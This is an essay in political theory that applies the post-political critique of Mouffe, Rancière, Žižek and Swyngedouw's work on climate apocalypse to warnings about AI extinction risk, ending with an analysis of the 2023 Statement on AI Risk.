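# Apocalyptic AI Risk Framing and the Post-Political Condition

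## What post-political theory claims and how it could be tested

The post-political condition is a term in political theory for a state of politics in which expert management and consensus replace conflict between rival visions of society. The term dates from the 1990s, after the Soviet bloc had collapsed and many centre-left parties in Western Europe had accepted market economics. The main writers on it are the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe and two philosophers, Jacques Rancière of France and Slavoj Žižek of Slovenia. A related term, depoliticization, refers to the process by which people come to treat a matter of choice and conflict as technical, necessary or beyond dispute. Governments can depoliticize a question by handing the decision to an independent agency, binding themselves to a fixed rule, or persuading the public that the question was never political.

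In 2010 the geographer Erik Swyngedouw used these ideas to criticize apocalyptic framing of climate change. Apocalyptic framing presents a danger as a possible end of humanity or civilization that demands urgent action. He argued that it unites "humanity" against a threat and so removes conflict over power and ownership from politics. Since 2023 prominent researchers and heads of AI companies have warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and some critics say these warnings are depoliticizing too. None of these critics seems to have worked through Swyngedouw's full argument for AI, so applying it to AI relies largely on inference from the theory.

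The claim about extinction is roughly that companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, before anyone has a reliable method of alignment. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend. A superintelligence with the wrong aims might treat human beings as an obstacle, and people would find it very hard to stop. That would make it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Whether this claim about the technology is true is a separate question from whether the warnings depoliticize AI, which they could do even if they are correct.

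### Mouffe: adversaries and enemies

Mouffe uses "politics" to mean the institutions and practices that order common life, such as parliaments, parties and courts. She uses "the political" to mean the dimension of conflict present in all social life, which those institutions have to handle and cannot abolish. Some of this conflict is antagonism, which Mouffe defines in *Agonistic Democracy and Populism* as conflict that has no rational solution. Two engineers who disagree about the load a bridge can bear can run a test, but people who disagree about whether to tax inherited wealth heavily cannot, because they must choose between alternatives that reason alone cannot rank.

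Mouffe then argues that people act politically as a "we", which has to be defined against a "they". Under some conditions "they" become enemies to be destroyed, a relation she takes from the German jurist Carl Schmitt. She thinks no agreement can include everyone, so democracy has the more modest task of turning enemies into adversaries, who attack each other's ideas vigorously but never question each other's right to defend them. She calls this relation agonism. It doesn't extend to people who reject the basic values and institutions of democracy, who remain enemies. It also requires that citizens can choose between real alternatives.

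Mouffe uses the concept of hegemony to explain why people tend to lose sight of alternatives. She holds that every social order expresses particular power relations and comes out of a struggle that excluded other ways of arranging society. Over time the winning practices become habits, people forget that anyone chose them, and the order looks natural. For example, making central banks independent of elected ministers was once a disputed reform, but in many countries it is now treated as common sense.

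In *On the Political* (2005), Mouffe therefore predicted that conflict without a legitimate outlet comes back in worse forms, as hostility between national, religious or ethnic groups, or as violence. She was arguing against the sociologists Ulrich Beck and Anthony Giddens, who thought that managing shared risks was displacing the contest between left and right over who gets what. She interpreted the rise of right-wing populism in Europe as an example of her prediction. More speculatively, she connected the terrorism of the early 2000s with a world order in which the United States was recasting its opponents as evil.

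Moral condemnation is part of the same pattern. Parties that no longer disagree much on policy can say little against outsiders except that they are immoral. In *The populist moment*, Mouffe (2019) gives the example of politicians who call right-wing populism "the brown plague" and so avoid asking what part they played in its rise. Mouffe (2018) argues in *Demonising populists won't work* that the tactic also backfires, because it strengthens the anti-establishment feeling that populist parties depend on.

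Mouffe's evidence for the prediction is weaker than her confidence suggests. Both articles also describe a steep rise in inequality and the impoverishment of much of the middle class, and the later one adds the austerity that followed the 2008 crisis. Those pressures could have fed populism even in countries where the main parties disagreed sharply. Mouffe makes no comparison in either article that would separate the effect of consensus from that of hardship.

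### Rancière: who counts as a speaker

Unlike Mouffe, who asks how opponents should fight, Rancière asks who gets to be an opponent at all. He calls the established order "police", a term that includes uniformed officers but also the running of institutions, the management of populations, and the whole distribution of people into places and functions. In *Against an ebbing tide*, an interview with Bowman and Stamp (2011), Rancière says that the word is not an insult and that police can be good or bad. The term applies to a well-run health service as much as to a secret service.

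Politics in Rancière's sense is rarer. Rulers usually appeal to some title to rule, such as birth, wealth or knowledge. Democracy is the exception, because it is the power of people who have no particular title to rule. Politics happens when such people act as the equals of those who govern them, which brings them into conflict with the order that gave them their place. Rancière calls them "the part of those who have no part" because they live and work in the community but don't count as speakers under its accepted divisions. One of his examples is the plebeians of ancient Rome, who had to establish that they were speaking before they could bargain over anything, because the patricians heard their speech as noise.

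Poland in the 1980s is a more recent example. Striking workers wanted better wages and conditions, but Žižek's *For a Leftist Appropriation of the European Legacy*, which summarizes Rancière's *Disagreement* (1995), argues that the real issue was their right to be heard as an equal partner. Žižek writes that the Communist leadership lost the moment it had to accept the trade union Solidarity as such a partner. People who demand to be heard in this way also claim to speak for everyone. When East German crowds first shouted "We are the people!" in 1989, those whom the regime called hooligans became the voice of the whole country. Žižek thinks the political opening closed when the slogan later became "We are one people!", a call to join West Germany.

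Rancière calls such a break dissensus. In *Ten Theses on Politics* he describes consensus as the cancelling of dissensus, a condition in which every group already has its place and nobody is left over to dispute the count. The American political theorist Jodi Dean notes in *Politics without Politics* that *Disagreement* blames this condition on the spread of law and expertise and on opinion polling. A poll presents the people as "identical to the sum of its parts", with every age bracket and occupation accounted for.

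Rancière does not think the closure is ever permanent. He told interviewers that governments present pension reform as a technical matter of contributions and projections, but that a projection raises the question of who is capable of thinking about the future, which reopens the quarrel over equality. Any forecast of catastrophe raises much the same question.

### Žižek's definition, and a disputed word

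In Žižek's definition of post-politics, which later writers rely on, parties with rival visions of society stop competing for power. Instead, enlightened technocrats (economists and public opinion specialists) work with liberal multiculturalists to negotiate between interests until they reach a compromise, which passes for a more or less universal consensus.

Žižek adds a stronger claim about the economy to Mouffe's and Rancière's accounts. He writes that the basic logic of the market is treated as neutral expert knowledge, and everyone else may bargain only within the limits it sets. Economists then dismiss workers who demand secure jobs as irrational and out of touch, without answering their arguments. In his view, conflict that has no place in the system returns from outside it, mainly as racism against immigrants. This resembles Mouffe's prediction, and racism is similarly weak evidence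 for the theory because it has many other causes and long predates the consensus of the 1990s.

Žižek uses an episode from his own past to show what he thinks post-politics loses. In 1988 the Yugoslav army arrested four journalists in Slovenia, and he joined a committee to protect their human rights. Three points of its programme concerned the accused. In the fourth, the committee called for circumstances in which such arrests would no longer be possible, a coded way of calling for the end of the socialist regime. Party officials complained of a hidden agenda and tried to keep the affair a minor legal matter. For Žižek the committee was doing politics proper, because a particular demand stood for a change in the whole order. Post-politics does what the officials tried to do, which is to limit each demand to its literal content.

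The origin of the word "post-politics" is disputed. Mouffe presents it as her own term for the blurring of the frontier between left and right. Žižek credited it to Rancière, who denied ever having used it. Rancière also rejects the idea itself. In an interview that Verso published as *The far right are succeeding again in appealing to the most primitive identity symbols*, he called the post-political outlook the ideology of "those who monopolize power today". He has opposed every announcement that politics or history is over, and in his view anyone who declares politics finished serves consensus. Later literature mostly sets this objection aside and places Rancière's *Disagreement* and Mouffe's *On the Political* in the same canon. *Seeds of Dystopia*, an introductory chapter to that literature, describes the post-political as a combination of the ideology of "the end of history" and institutions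 that reduce politics to managing economic necessity.

### Where the theorists part

Putting the three writers in one canon hides a disagreement. Mouffe wants to keep parliaments, elections and civil liberties. Her programme includes confronting dominant economic interests, but she says explicitly that it does not require giving up liberal-democratic institutions. In her view, those institutions lack a fight between parties that offer different things.

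Rancière would not count such a fight as politics on that ground alone. He describes "para-politics" as one of several ways philosophers have tried to tame politics. It accepts conflict but turns it into a regulated contest for office between recognized parties. Eurozine's *On Jacques Rancière* argues that once conflict becomes an "agonic procedure", those who had no part become one more part of the police order. That phrase comes uncomfortably close to describing Mouffe's remedy. She could reply that her adversaries fight over the shape of the whole order, not just over who the ministers are. Still, an election between a party that would nationalize the AI companies and one that would leave them alone could satisfy Mouffe completely, while Rancière would want to know who had been unable to speak during the campaign.

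Žižek is closer to Rancière on this, and his test is whether anyone questions the rule of capital. The same debate can therefore seem political to one of these writers and depoliticized to another, so calling it "depoliticized" means little without saying whose standard applies.

### Four signs, and what would count against them

Dean, who also writes from the left, finds the diagnosis unconvincing at best. She argues that left-wing theorists mistake their own defeats for the end of politics. In the United States of the 2000s, the right enlarged the powers of the presidency, moved wealth to the richest one percent and extended surveillance. Calling the period post-political hides these political achievements. She also disagrees with Rancière about the polls, since American polls of that decade showed a country split in two. Instead of rule by experts, she saw gut instinct and religious faith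 pushing expert knowledge aside while financial regulation collapsed, and she thought more technical administration would have been an improvement. She also points out that anyone who has political grounds for calling a situation post-political has shown that it is not entirely so.

These objections weaken the claim about a whole era more than claims about single issues, because a country can fight bitterly over abortion and taxes while leaving some other question to specialists. But they also show how easily the theory can absorb any evidence, since agreement can be read as depoliticization and an outburst of anger as the return of the excluded conflict. Stating in advance what would count against the theory would address this problem. *Nothing on the news but the establishment blues* offers a precedent from media research, a framework for judging whether news coverage opens or closes democratic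 debate about existing social structures and alternatives to them. Four signs follow from Mouffe, Rancière and Žižek. They are cruder than that framework but can be used on laws and campaigns as well as texts, though applying them to AI is an inference.

One sign of post-politics, drawn from Mouffe, is that speakers name no opponents. If a political "we" needs a "they", then a debate in which everybody stands on one side against a threat has no adversaries. Mouffe tells her own camp to begin by defining one. In the AI debate, the sign is present where speakers trace the danger to the technology itself, or to a race that nobody chose, and mention no company, investor or ministry that gains from it. Naming such opponents is evidence against the sign, provided that the dispute is over a choice. Calling a chief executive evil does not qualify, because Mouffe treats moral condemnation as a symptom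 of post-politics. Talk of war does not qualify either, because Žižek adds "ultra-politics", which recasts political conflict as a war between Us and Them, to Rancière's list of ways to tame politics.

One sign of the post-political condition is that changes to ownership and control are not among the options. This sign comes from Žižek's account of economic logic as neutral knowledge, and Mouffe's complaint about parties that saw no alternative to the market supports it. The sign is present if proposals range from voluntary standards through safety tests to more research funding, but all of them leave the same companies owning the models and deciding what to build. Proposals for public ownership, for breaking companies up or for giving workers a say over development would count against it. A ban would partly count against it, because it takes the decision whether to build away from the owners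 but leaves their property alone. A bill or a party programme counts far more than a journal article, because Mouffe's standard is whether citizens can actually choose the alternative.

One sign of post-politics is that decisions pass to experts. All three writers describe this, Mouffe most plainly when she calls post-political politics "a domain reserved to experts". It is also the sign most prone to false positives. Legislators can take advice from engineers without giving up any power, and a parliament that lets a central bank set interest rates, to shield long-term decisions from elections, can take that power back. The problem begins when specialists settle a question of value, such as how much risk of catastrophe is worth running for whose benefit, and dismiss those who object as ignorant of the science. If elected politicians overrule the experts, or if experts publicly disagree about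 what society should want, that is evidence that the sign is absent. Dean describes an America where expert authority was losing ground, a reminder that the opposite of expert rule may be worse.

The claim that people without standing cannot enter the debate comes from Rancière, for whom an invitation does not count as entry. A government that adds a trade union to its advisory panel on AI has given the union a place. Rancière would call this "police", his term for the order that assigns people their places, though possibly good police. Evidence against the claim would be a case where people nobody had thought to consult, such as workers who label training data or residents beside a data centre, forced their way into the argument, spoke for the public at large and changed what the argument was about. Observers will often disagree about whether this has happened. A local protest would probably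 meet the standard if it turned a complaint about a cooling system into a dispute over who should decide on AI at all, but probably not if it only won a quieter system.

Even if all four signs appeared together, they would show only that people treat AI as something outside politics, not that talk of extinction caused them to. Software policy was arguably a specialists' field long before 2023. Testing whether the warnings had this effect would require comparing the same debate before and after they spread, or comparing people who have read them with people who have not.

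The founding texts say little about how such an effect would work, since they mostly discuss markets, parties and the aftermath of the Cold War. The closest they come to describing a mechanism is a passage on the Holocaust. Žižek, following Rancière, argues that public opinion has come to treat it as an evil so radical that no political account could explain it, and that this view discourages people from politics and subordinates politics to a more fundamental ethics. His argument concerns a past crime, while Swyngedouw's concerns a future catastrophe.

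## Swyngedouw's argument about climate apocalypse and its critics

Swyngedouw (2009) first made the argument in a conference paper, *Climate Change as Post-Political and Post-Democratic Populism*, and published a revised version a year later as "Apocalypse Forever?". He observed that climate change had never had so much political attention, yet Mouffe, Rancière and Žižek were describing a public life largely without politics. Swyngedouw thought the two were connected, because the way politicians, scientists and campaigners talked about the climate was helping to produce the post-political condition. He wrote that he was accepting the philosophers' account of the period "at face value", so his paper can't confirm that the period was post-political. At most it can show that climate politics fits their description and helps to sustain the condition.

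The consensus Swyngedouw had in mind did exist, at least on the science. In *Post-Political Communication and Sustainability*, Hammond (2021) collects figures for the mid-2000s, when Al Gore released *An Inconvenient Truth* and the British government published the Stern Review on the economics of climate change. British news coverage of climate change quadrupled between 2003 and 2006, and by then 99.59 percent of British press coverage emphasized human causes. But people who agree about causes can still disagree about remedies, and much of Swyngedouw's argument concerns how agreement about causes came to be taken for agreement about remedies.

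### From the science to the carbon market

Swyngedouw borrows a distinction between matters of fact and matters of concern from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. It is a matter of fact that burning coal, oil and gas raises the level of carbon dioxide in the air, but what to do about it is a matter of concern, which people with different interests will answer differently. Swyngedouw accepts the science and calls those who reject it mavericks, but he objects that politicians and campaigners treat the facts as if they settled the policy. Someone who accepts every measurement could still ask whether rich countries should cut emissions first, or who should support miners when the pits close. In his account, such questions are left out of the debate.

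They had not dropped out of international negotiations. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound rich countries to new limits but exempted developing ones. This was an open quarrel over who should bear the cost, but nobody in it questioned the market economy. Swyngedouw could answer that a post-political consensus leaves room for this sort of quarrel.

In Swyngedouw's account, fear holds the consensus together. He lists images that sustain this fear, including water shortages, stronger hurricanes, melting ice and spreading disease, and calls such images "extraordinarily powerful in disavowing or displacing social conflict". He says less about how they do this. Larry Lohmann, who shares much of his outlook, explains it more clearly in *Fetishisms of Apocalypse* (2014), published in The Occupied Times. Lohmann writes that at public meetings on environmental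 politics, someone in the front row will stand up, recite a list of terrifying trends and ask what the point of the discussion is. The speaker assumes that nobody could want a catastrophe that kills everyone. On that assumption, there is no need to ask who profits from causing it, and the difference between a hotel cleaner and a hedge fund manager stops mattering.

Swyngedouw's *Apocalypse Now! Fear and Doomsday Pleasures* (2013) added a distinction between a catastrophe, which is irreversible, and a crisis, which is a temporary problem that competent people can manage. He argues that leaders talk of catastrophe mainly to get permission for crisis management, and he saw the same thing in the bank rescues after 2007, when governments warned of economic collapse and asked the public to trust them to repair the economy. The comparison supports his argument less than he thinks, because leaders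 made little use of any mandate that talk of climate catastrophe gave them. Governments rescued the banks at enormous cost, but by his own account they did "nothing substantial" about the climate in the four years after Prince Charles warned in 2009 that 100 months remained to act.

Swyngedouw uses a concept from the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan to explain the focus on carbon dioxide. Lacan's *objet petit a* is the thing that sets a person's desire going and stands in for something larger and out of reach. In a lecture that the European Center for Populism Studies summarized, ECPS (2025), Swyngedouw compared it to the fetishist's shoe, which spares the fetishist from dealing with a whole person. He argues that CO2 has this role in climate politics. People who want a fairer and greener world come to want lower emissions, which they can measure and trade, and lose sight of the economic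 relations that produce the emissions.

But CO2 is the main cause of the warming. A perfectly equal society that burned the same amount of coal would heat the planet just as much, so attention to the gas can't be only a displacement of some deeper wish. Swyngedouw has a stronger point when he complains that policy treats every tonne as identical, whatever its source. A tonne from a village's cooking fires has the same effect on the atmosphere as a tonne from a private jet, but most people would think it less fair to demand that the village eliminate its tonne.

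Swyngedouw then turns to carbon markets. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited rich countries' emissions and let them trade allowances or buy credits from projects elsewhere. He reports that trade in carbon futures and options on the European Climate Exchange grew from nothing in 2005 to 463 million tonnes in June 2009, at prices that swung from over 30 euros to under 10. He regards this as a remedy from within the system that caused the problem, and says ironically that everyone must change radically "so that nothing really has to change".

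The timing is a problem for any claim that fear produced the carbon markets. Negotiators wrote emissions trading into the Kyoto Protocol nearly a decade before the surge of publicity that Hammond describes, and economists had recommended it to keep costs down. Apocalyptic talk may have helped protect the policy from criticism once it existed, but Swyngedouw doesn't distinguish between fear creating the markets and fear protecting them.

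In the Book of Revelation, the end of the world brings salvation for the faithful, and revolutionaries who predicted the collapse of capitalism expected a better society to follow. Swyngedouw's last step is to argue that the climate apocalypse holds no such promise. He calls it "apocalypse forever", an end that is always near and never comes. The phrase is from the German critic Klaus Scherpe and gives the 2010 article its title. In Swyngedouw's view, no event will ever divide the old order from a new one, so all that remains is to keep managing. But any danger that people keep averting will seem forever postponed. This was also true of nuclear war in the 1980s, and it would be strange to treat each year without one as proof that the fear served some other purpose.

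Swyngedouw thinks that bodies such as the Kyoto Protocol institutionalize this kind of politics. He calls them "post-democratic", a term he takes from the British political scientist Colin Crouch, among others, meaning that elections continue while decisions are made elsewhere. Under Kyoto, participants calculate risks, assess their own performance, bargain between recognized interests and apply accounting rules. Citizens don't vote on questions such as how to count the carbon in a plantation. But elected politicians could still stay out or leave. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada's government announced in 2011 that it was leaving. Because governments could abandon it so easily, the protocol looks more like a weak treaty than a new form of rule.

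### Eight populist features

Swyngedouw calls this way of talking populist, by which he means that speakers unite "the people" against an outside threat and ask those in power to remove it without changing the social order. His argument yields eight features of such talk. Some of the climate examples below are his, and others are campaigns that fit these features.

- Everyone is a potential victim. In March 2009 Prince Charles warned of severe consequences "for every person on this earth".
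- Society appears as one body without classes. The founder of Britain's 10:10 campaign wanted individuals, businesses, the military and the monarchy all to cut their emissions by 10 percent in 2010.
- The enemy comes from outside. Campaigners speak of excess CO2 as an intruder that has upset a healthy climate.
- Supposedly neutral experts provide the authority. Youth for Climate and similar movements tell governments to listen to the scientists.
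- No group has a special part in bringing change about, as workers do for Marxists and women for feminists. The UN's Climate Neutral Now scheme asks every citizen to measure, reduce and offset emissions.
- Demands go to people who already hold power. Greta Thunberg took hers to the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2019.
- The politics has no proper name, such as socialism or liberalism. Its substitute is "sustainability", a word that Greenpeace and George Bush could both endorse.
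- There is no positive project. A target of 350 parts per million of CO2 leaves open what kind of society would meet it.

The features overlap considerably. A text that treats humanity as a single victim will probably also ignore class and name no group as the agent of change, so these three features may count as only one piece of evidence. The list has also grown to ten points in 2021, eleven in 2022 and twelve in 2025.

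"Populism" is an awkward name for the climate politics Swyngedouw describes, though the eight features are useful without the label. Swyngedouw (2022), in *(Il)liberal Climate Populism*, counts the belief that elites are betraying the people among the marks of populism, but he then describes a climate politics that petitions elites for help. This resembles populism without the anger at elites. Sconfienza (2022), in *What Does "Environmental Populism" Mean?*, reviewed four things that scholars call by that name, including right-wing climate denial and the populism of environmental movements, and recommended giving up the label.

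### An apocalypse that has already happened

Swyngedouw's 2010 argument describes an apocalypse that never arrives, but by 2013 he was saying that it already had. In *Apocalypse Now!* he rejects two responses he finds common among leftists and environmentalists: urging individuals to recycle, and announcing with some satisfaction that Marxists had predicted the disaster. He would instead tell Al Gore and Prince Charles not to worry, because the catastrophe they fear is "already here" for people who fight over water or flee ruined land. He describes the apocalypse as "combined and uneven", a prospect for some and everyday life for others, and thinks a new politics can begin only by recognizing this.

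In later versions of the argument, Swyngedouw says more about why people who know all this don't act on it. He uses a formula from the psychoanalyst Octave Mannoni, "I know well, but all the same", to describe someone who accepts the science and carries on as before. In a Spanish-language article, *El apocalipsis es decepcionante* (Swyngedouw, 2021), he sorts activists into two neurotic types. The hysteric keeps demanding that the authorities do the right thing, and so confirms their authority. The obsessive recycles, gives up meat and feels that everything would collapse if the effort stopped. Swyngedouw also says in the article that climate activism deserves every possible support, which is hard to reconcile with this diagnosis.

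In the 2022 paper, Swyngedouw adds that "humanity" can't be saved because it doesn't yet exist. He takes this idea from the French writer Maurice Blanchot, who argued during the Cold War that talk of saving humanity from the bomb presupposed a community nobody had built. Swyngedouw sees inequality and war as evidence that this community still doesn't exist, and argues that it must be created before it can be saved. He also notes that global carbon emissions rose by 65 percent between 1990 and 2018, despite climate summits, carbon markets and warnings.

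In his July 2025 lecture, reported by ECPS, Swyngedouw asked the audience to replace "CO2" with "migrant" in familiar climate slogans and notice how well the slogans still worked. He cited figures that attribute nearly half of energy-related CO2 to the top tenth of emitters and 0.2 percent to the bottom tenth. He mentioned AI only as a growing consumer of electricity.

The swap is a good classroom exercise, but it obscures the most important difference, which is that migrants have rights and are harmed by being expelled, whereas a molecule cannot be wronged. People do suffer when governments cut emissions badly, for instance by clearing farmers off land for biofuel crops, but that is an argument about particular policies.

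The claim that the catastrophe is already here changes the theory more than Swyngedouw acknowledges. He still uses the word "apocalypse", but he uses it to start a political conflict by pointing out who suffers now and who doesn't. If that works, apocalyptic language can politicize. The depoliticizing effect would then come from the narrower claims that the danger lies in the future and that it threatens everyone alike.

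### The marchers in Copenhagen

In December 2009, five months after the date on Swyngedouw's draft, governments met in Copenhagen for the UN climate summit COP15. About 100,000 people marched through the city on 12 December. The geographers Chatterton, Featherstone and Routledge took part in the protests and drew on them to argue against Swyngedouw in *Articulating Climate Justice in Copenhagen* (2012). Many protesters rejected the official remedies as well as the delay. An alternative summit in a sports centre issued a declaration that called for leaving fossil fuels in the ground, community control over production, and reparations from rich countries to poor ones. Climate Justice Now!, a network of more than 160 organizations, opposed carbon trading in every form, which put it in conflict with the more mainstream Climate Action Network.

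Chatterton and colleagues agree with Swyngedouw that a "carbon consensus" exists, and name the 10:10 campaign as part of it. They object that he mistakes attempts to depoliticize the climate for the whole of climate politics. They also think he and the philosophers he follows look for conflict mainly within nations, and so miss alliances such as the one between opponents of a bioethanol project in the Philippines and peasant organizations across Asia.

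In a separate article, *The Contested Politics of Climate Change and the Crisis of Neo-liberalism*, Featherstone (2013) describes a dispute over ownership. In the summer of 2009 the Danish company Vestas decided to close its two British wind turbine factories, with the loss of more than 600 jobs. Workers occupied the plant on the Isle of Wight for 18 days and demanded that the government take it over and restart production. Managers refused to let in enough food, so supporters smuggled it or threw it in. The workers had a stake in green policy but had not been consulted on it, and they were asking who should own the means of carrying it out. Featherstone admits that environmentalists greeted the alliance with trade unionists as something new, which suggests that the two groups were usually far apart.

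These cases refute the claim that climate politics contains no real conflict. They are weaker evidence against a claim about official policy, because the workers didn't get their nationalized factory and the delegates in Copenhagen didn't adopt the protesters' programme. The geographers were also participants, with an interest in finding that the protests had altered the debate.

The activists themselves thought there was a consensus to break. Hammond cites Anneleen Kenis and Erik Mathijs's study of Climate Justice Action, one of the groups behind the Copenhagen protests, which campaigned under slogans such as "forget shorter showers" and "climate change is not an environmental issue". Its members tried to avoid talk of a ticking clock because they thought it was depoliticizing, but some slipped into an apocalyptic vision anyway. This is perhaps the best evidence for Swyngedouw in the dispute,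 because it shows the tendency he describes even among people who were trying to resist it.

McCarthy (2013), in *We Have Never Been "Post-political"*, points to an earlier attempt at depoliticization. In the decades around 1900, American reformers of the Progressive Era tried to take the management of forests, water and land out of politics and give it to experts. McCarthy calls the attempt "an utter failure". Business interests gained influence in agencies that were supposed to be insulated from them, and in time captured some of them. Scientists brought their own politics to their work, and people who lived under the new rules resisted and changed them. On this account, officials keep trying to depoliticize policy but seldom succeed. McCarthy nevertheless concedes to Swyngedouw that formal climate policy takes capitalism almost completely for granted and that this is "tremendously limiting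 politically".

Lohmann, by contrast, suspects that apocalyptic stories are "all too political", because they give power to technocrats and the already privileged. His example is Thomas Malthus, who in 1798 imagined a growing population sinking the world into "universal night". The story helped to justify harsher treatment of the English poor in 1834 and famine policies in British India. If Lohmann is right, the people who tell such stories are taking a side while appearing neutral. That is a better starting point for research than the idea that politics has vanished, because researchers can ask who gained from the stories.

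### Climate politics after 2010

Both Swyngedouw and his critics can point to later events for support. Britain's commitment in June 2019 to net zero emissions by 2050 is a very clear example of what Swyngedouw meant. The Committee on Climate Change, an unelected advisory body, proposed the target, and it became law within weeks. The Chancellor expected it to cost more than a trillion pounds, but, as Hammond stresses, no party had put it in a manifesto and voters had no chance to debate it.

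The agreement did not last. In October 2025 the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which her own party had strengthened six years earlier. *What makes climate change a populist issue?* offers a likely reason for such reversals. Populists do well by attacking claims of necessity, so governments create an easy target when they present climate policy as forced on them by an emergency. A researcher at Leeds Beckett University (2025) adds that right-wing populists may also adopt climate politics and reshape it for their own ends. Both observations fit Mouffe's prediction that conflict without an outlet returns in another form, and they suggest that the post-political phase, where there was one, can be short.

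The United States fits the thesis worse. Swyngedouw wrote in 2009 that the few remaining sceptics were losing ground everywhere. That summer the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a national carbon market by 219 votes to 212, but the bill died in the Senate. Donald Trump, a climate sceptic, later became president and twice ordered the country out of the Paris climate agreement. When Congress did pass a large programme of clean energy subsidies in 2022, no Republican voted for it. American voters have had a clear choice between parties on climate policy for most of the period since the article appeared. A defender could reply that both parties protect private ownership, so their quarrel is shallow. Dannemann (2024), in *Populism and Anti-Populism in Climate Politics*, likewise doubts that the real conflict is between "bad" populists and everyone else. But a dispute over whether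 to have a climate policy at all is surely about more than which technology to choose.

In France the conflict came from outside the parties. The yellow vests began blocking roads in November 2018 over a planned rise in fuel taxes, which the government defended as a measure against climate change. The protesters complained that officials talked about the end of the world while they themselves worried about the end of the month. The government dropped the increase within three weeks. By then the protesters also wanted the wealth tax back and the right to call referendums, so a dispute over the price of diesel had become one over who should pay and who should decide. Rancière's theory describes this shift rather well. Swyngedouw's theory describes the tax better than the revolt, because drivers in the provinces still saw their interests as different from those of Paris despite the universal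 threat.

Extinction Rebellion, which started in Britain in 2018, seems at first to support Swyngedouw's argument. It named itself after the apocalypse, and its third demand was headed "Beyond politics". Its donors included hedge funds, which had reportedly given £50,000 by April 2019, and a group of American philanthropists and investors who gave about £500,000 that summer. Hammond thinks its talk of emergency closed down debate, as the catastrophism of the decade before had done.

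Under that heading, however, Extinction Rebellion wanted a citizens' assembly, drawn by lot from the general public, whose decisions the government would have to follow. Mouffe would object that an assembly seeking agreement avoids the contest between parties. Rancière has less reason to object, since he regards drawing lots as the purest democratic procedure, one that gives power to people with no special title to it. The demand would also have taken a decision away from elites rather than only asking them to act.

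The Green New Deal is the strongest counterexample to the claim that apocalyptic talk rules out a positive project. In January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that the world would end in 12 years if nobody dealt with climate change, and she used that deadline to argue for redistribution. About two weeks later she introduced a resolution that called for a ten-year national mobilization, with guaranteed jobs and health care for all. The plan had a proper name, a vision of a different society and many opponents.

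Mouffe drew a similar lesson in *Towards a Green Democratic Revolution* (2022). She argued that the pandemic and the climate crisis had made people want protection, which right-wing populists could offer through nationalism and companies through digital control. She wanted the left to offer it first, by linking the defence of the planet to other democratic demands in a fight against supporters of the neoliberal order. Fear for the planet is one of the emotions she wanted the left to use. Swyngedouw relies on Mouffe for his idea of the political, but she sees the climate crisis as a chance to draw the political frontier that he says climate talk erases. Her book is a proposal and the Green New Deal resolution never became law, so neither shows that the strategy succeeds, but both show that people can combine fear for the planet with political conflict.

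### Could anything refute the thesis?

Swyngedouw can answer most of these examples. In *The Non-political Politics of Climate Change* (2013), he wrote that people under a post-political consensus may disagree only about technologies, organization, managerial detail and timing, not about the social order that frames the problem. By this standard, even a bitter fight over a carbon tax is not evidence against him.

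The rule makes the thesis very hard to refute, because Swyngedouw can dismiss any uproar as not "properly" political. He can dismiss even explicitly anti-capitalist protest, since his 2025 lecture groups radical activists with those whose protests are "impotent acting out". Francesca Kilpatrick, introducing an interview with him, describes his recent work as a study of how political "so-called 'political' movements" such as Occupy really are. He does accept some movements as political, and Featherstone notes that he treated the Greek protests against austerity as a genuine egalitarian alternative. But his 2013 article mentions the Copenhagen summit only as a failure of elites, leaves out the marchers, and gives no test that would have let a reader predict that the Athens protests would count.

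Ross Beveridge and Philippe Koch, who study cities, called this "the post-political trap" in a 2017 article. A theory that reserves the word "politics" for rare and heroic ruptures offers little to people who organize tenants or contest a planning decision, and implies that their efforts don't amount to much. It may therefore discourage the political activity that its proponents say is missing.

A more careful defence is that consensus is only an attempt to foreclose conflict. Kenis and Matthias Lievens, two Belgian scholars sympathetic to the critique, treat post-politics as a way of representing society. Conflicts of interest continue, but technical or consensual language makes them hard to see and therefore hard to fight over. Swyngedouw leaves room for this when he writes of the "contested consolidation" of post-politics. On this reading, the thesis is consistent with Copenhagen, where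 protesters were contesting such an attempt, and with McCarthy's captured agencies.

This defence can show that someone tried to close a debate, but not that the debate closed, so a critic who uses it must name something that people stopped arguing about. McCarthy's concession supplies the obvious candidate, which is who owns and controls the economy that produces the emissions. That version of the thesis can be proved wrong, and events in Britain in 2019 nearly did so. On 1 May the House of Commons declared a climate emergency, without a vote, on a motion from the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn. In December Labour fought a general election on a manifesto that called for public ownership of the energy networks as part of its climate programme. The same party had used the language of emergency and put ownership on the ballot within eight months. It lost heavily, for reasons that had more to do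 with Brexit, and in 2024 it won with a more modest plan for a state-owned company that would invest in clean energy alongside private firms.

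## Humanity as the threatened party

The idea that everyone is a potential victim carries over to AI more easily than the rest of Swyngedouw's eight features. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence. The signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and rank that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. They don't mention who is creating it, who should reduce it or who would pay. Several signatories were developing AI themselves, whereas a pandemic usually has no maker.

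In the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The heads of two smaller companies, Inflection AI and Stability AI, also signed. The Center for AI Safety sorts the names into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Amodei and Hassabis are in the first group with university professors, and Altman is in the second with the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. The list shows where each person works, but the grouping doesn't separate those who build the systems from those who would only live with them. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center called the signatories a "historic coalition". The only division it mentioned was that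 Meta's leaders had not signed.

The statement is post-political by the test drawn from Mouffe, because its signatories name no opponent. But the test is harsh on so short a text. Rivals will sign the same sentence only if it leaves out whatever they disagree about, and the Center wrote in its preamble that it wanted to "open up discussion". Its director, Dan Hendrycks, also presented extinction as something to confront in addition to immediate risks such as misinformation. The list of names is better evidence of how little the statement required of its signatories, since a chief executive could sign it and then start training a larger model without breaking any promise.

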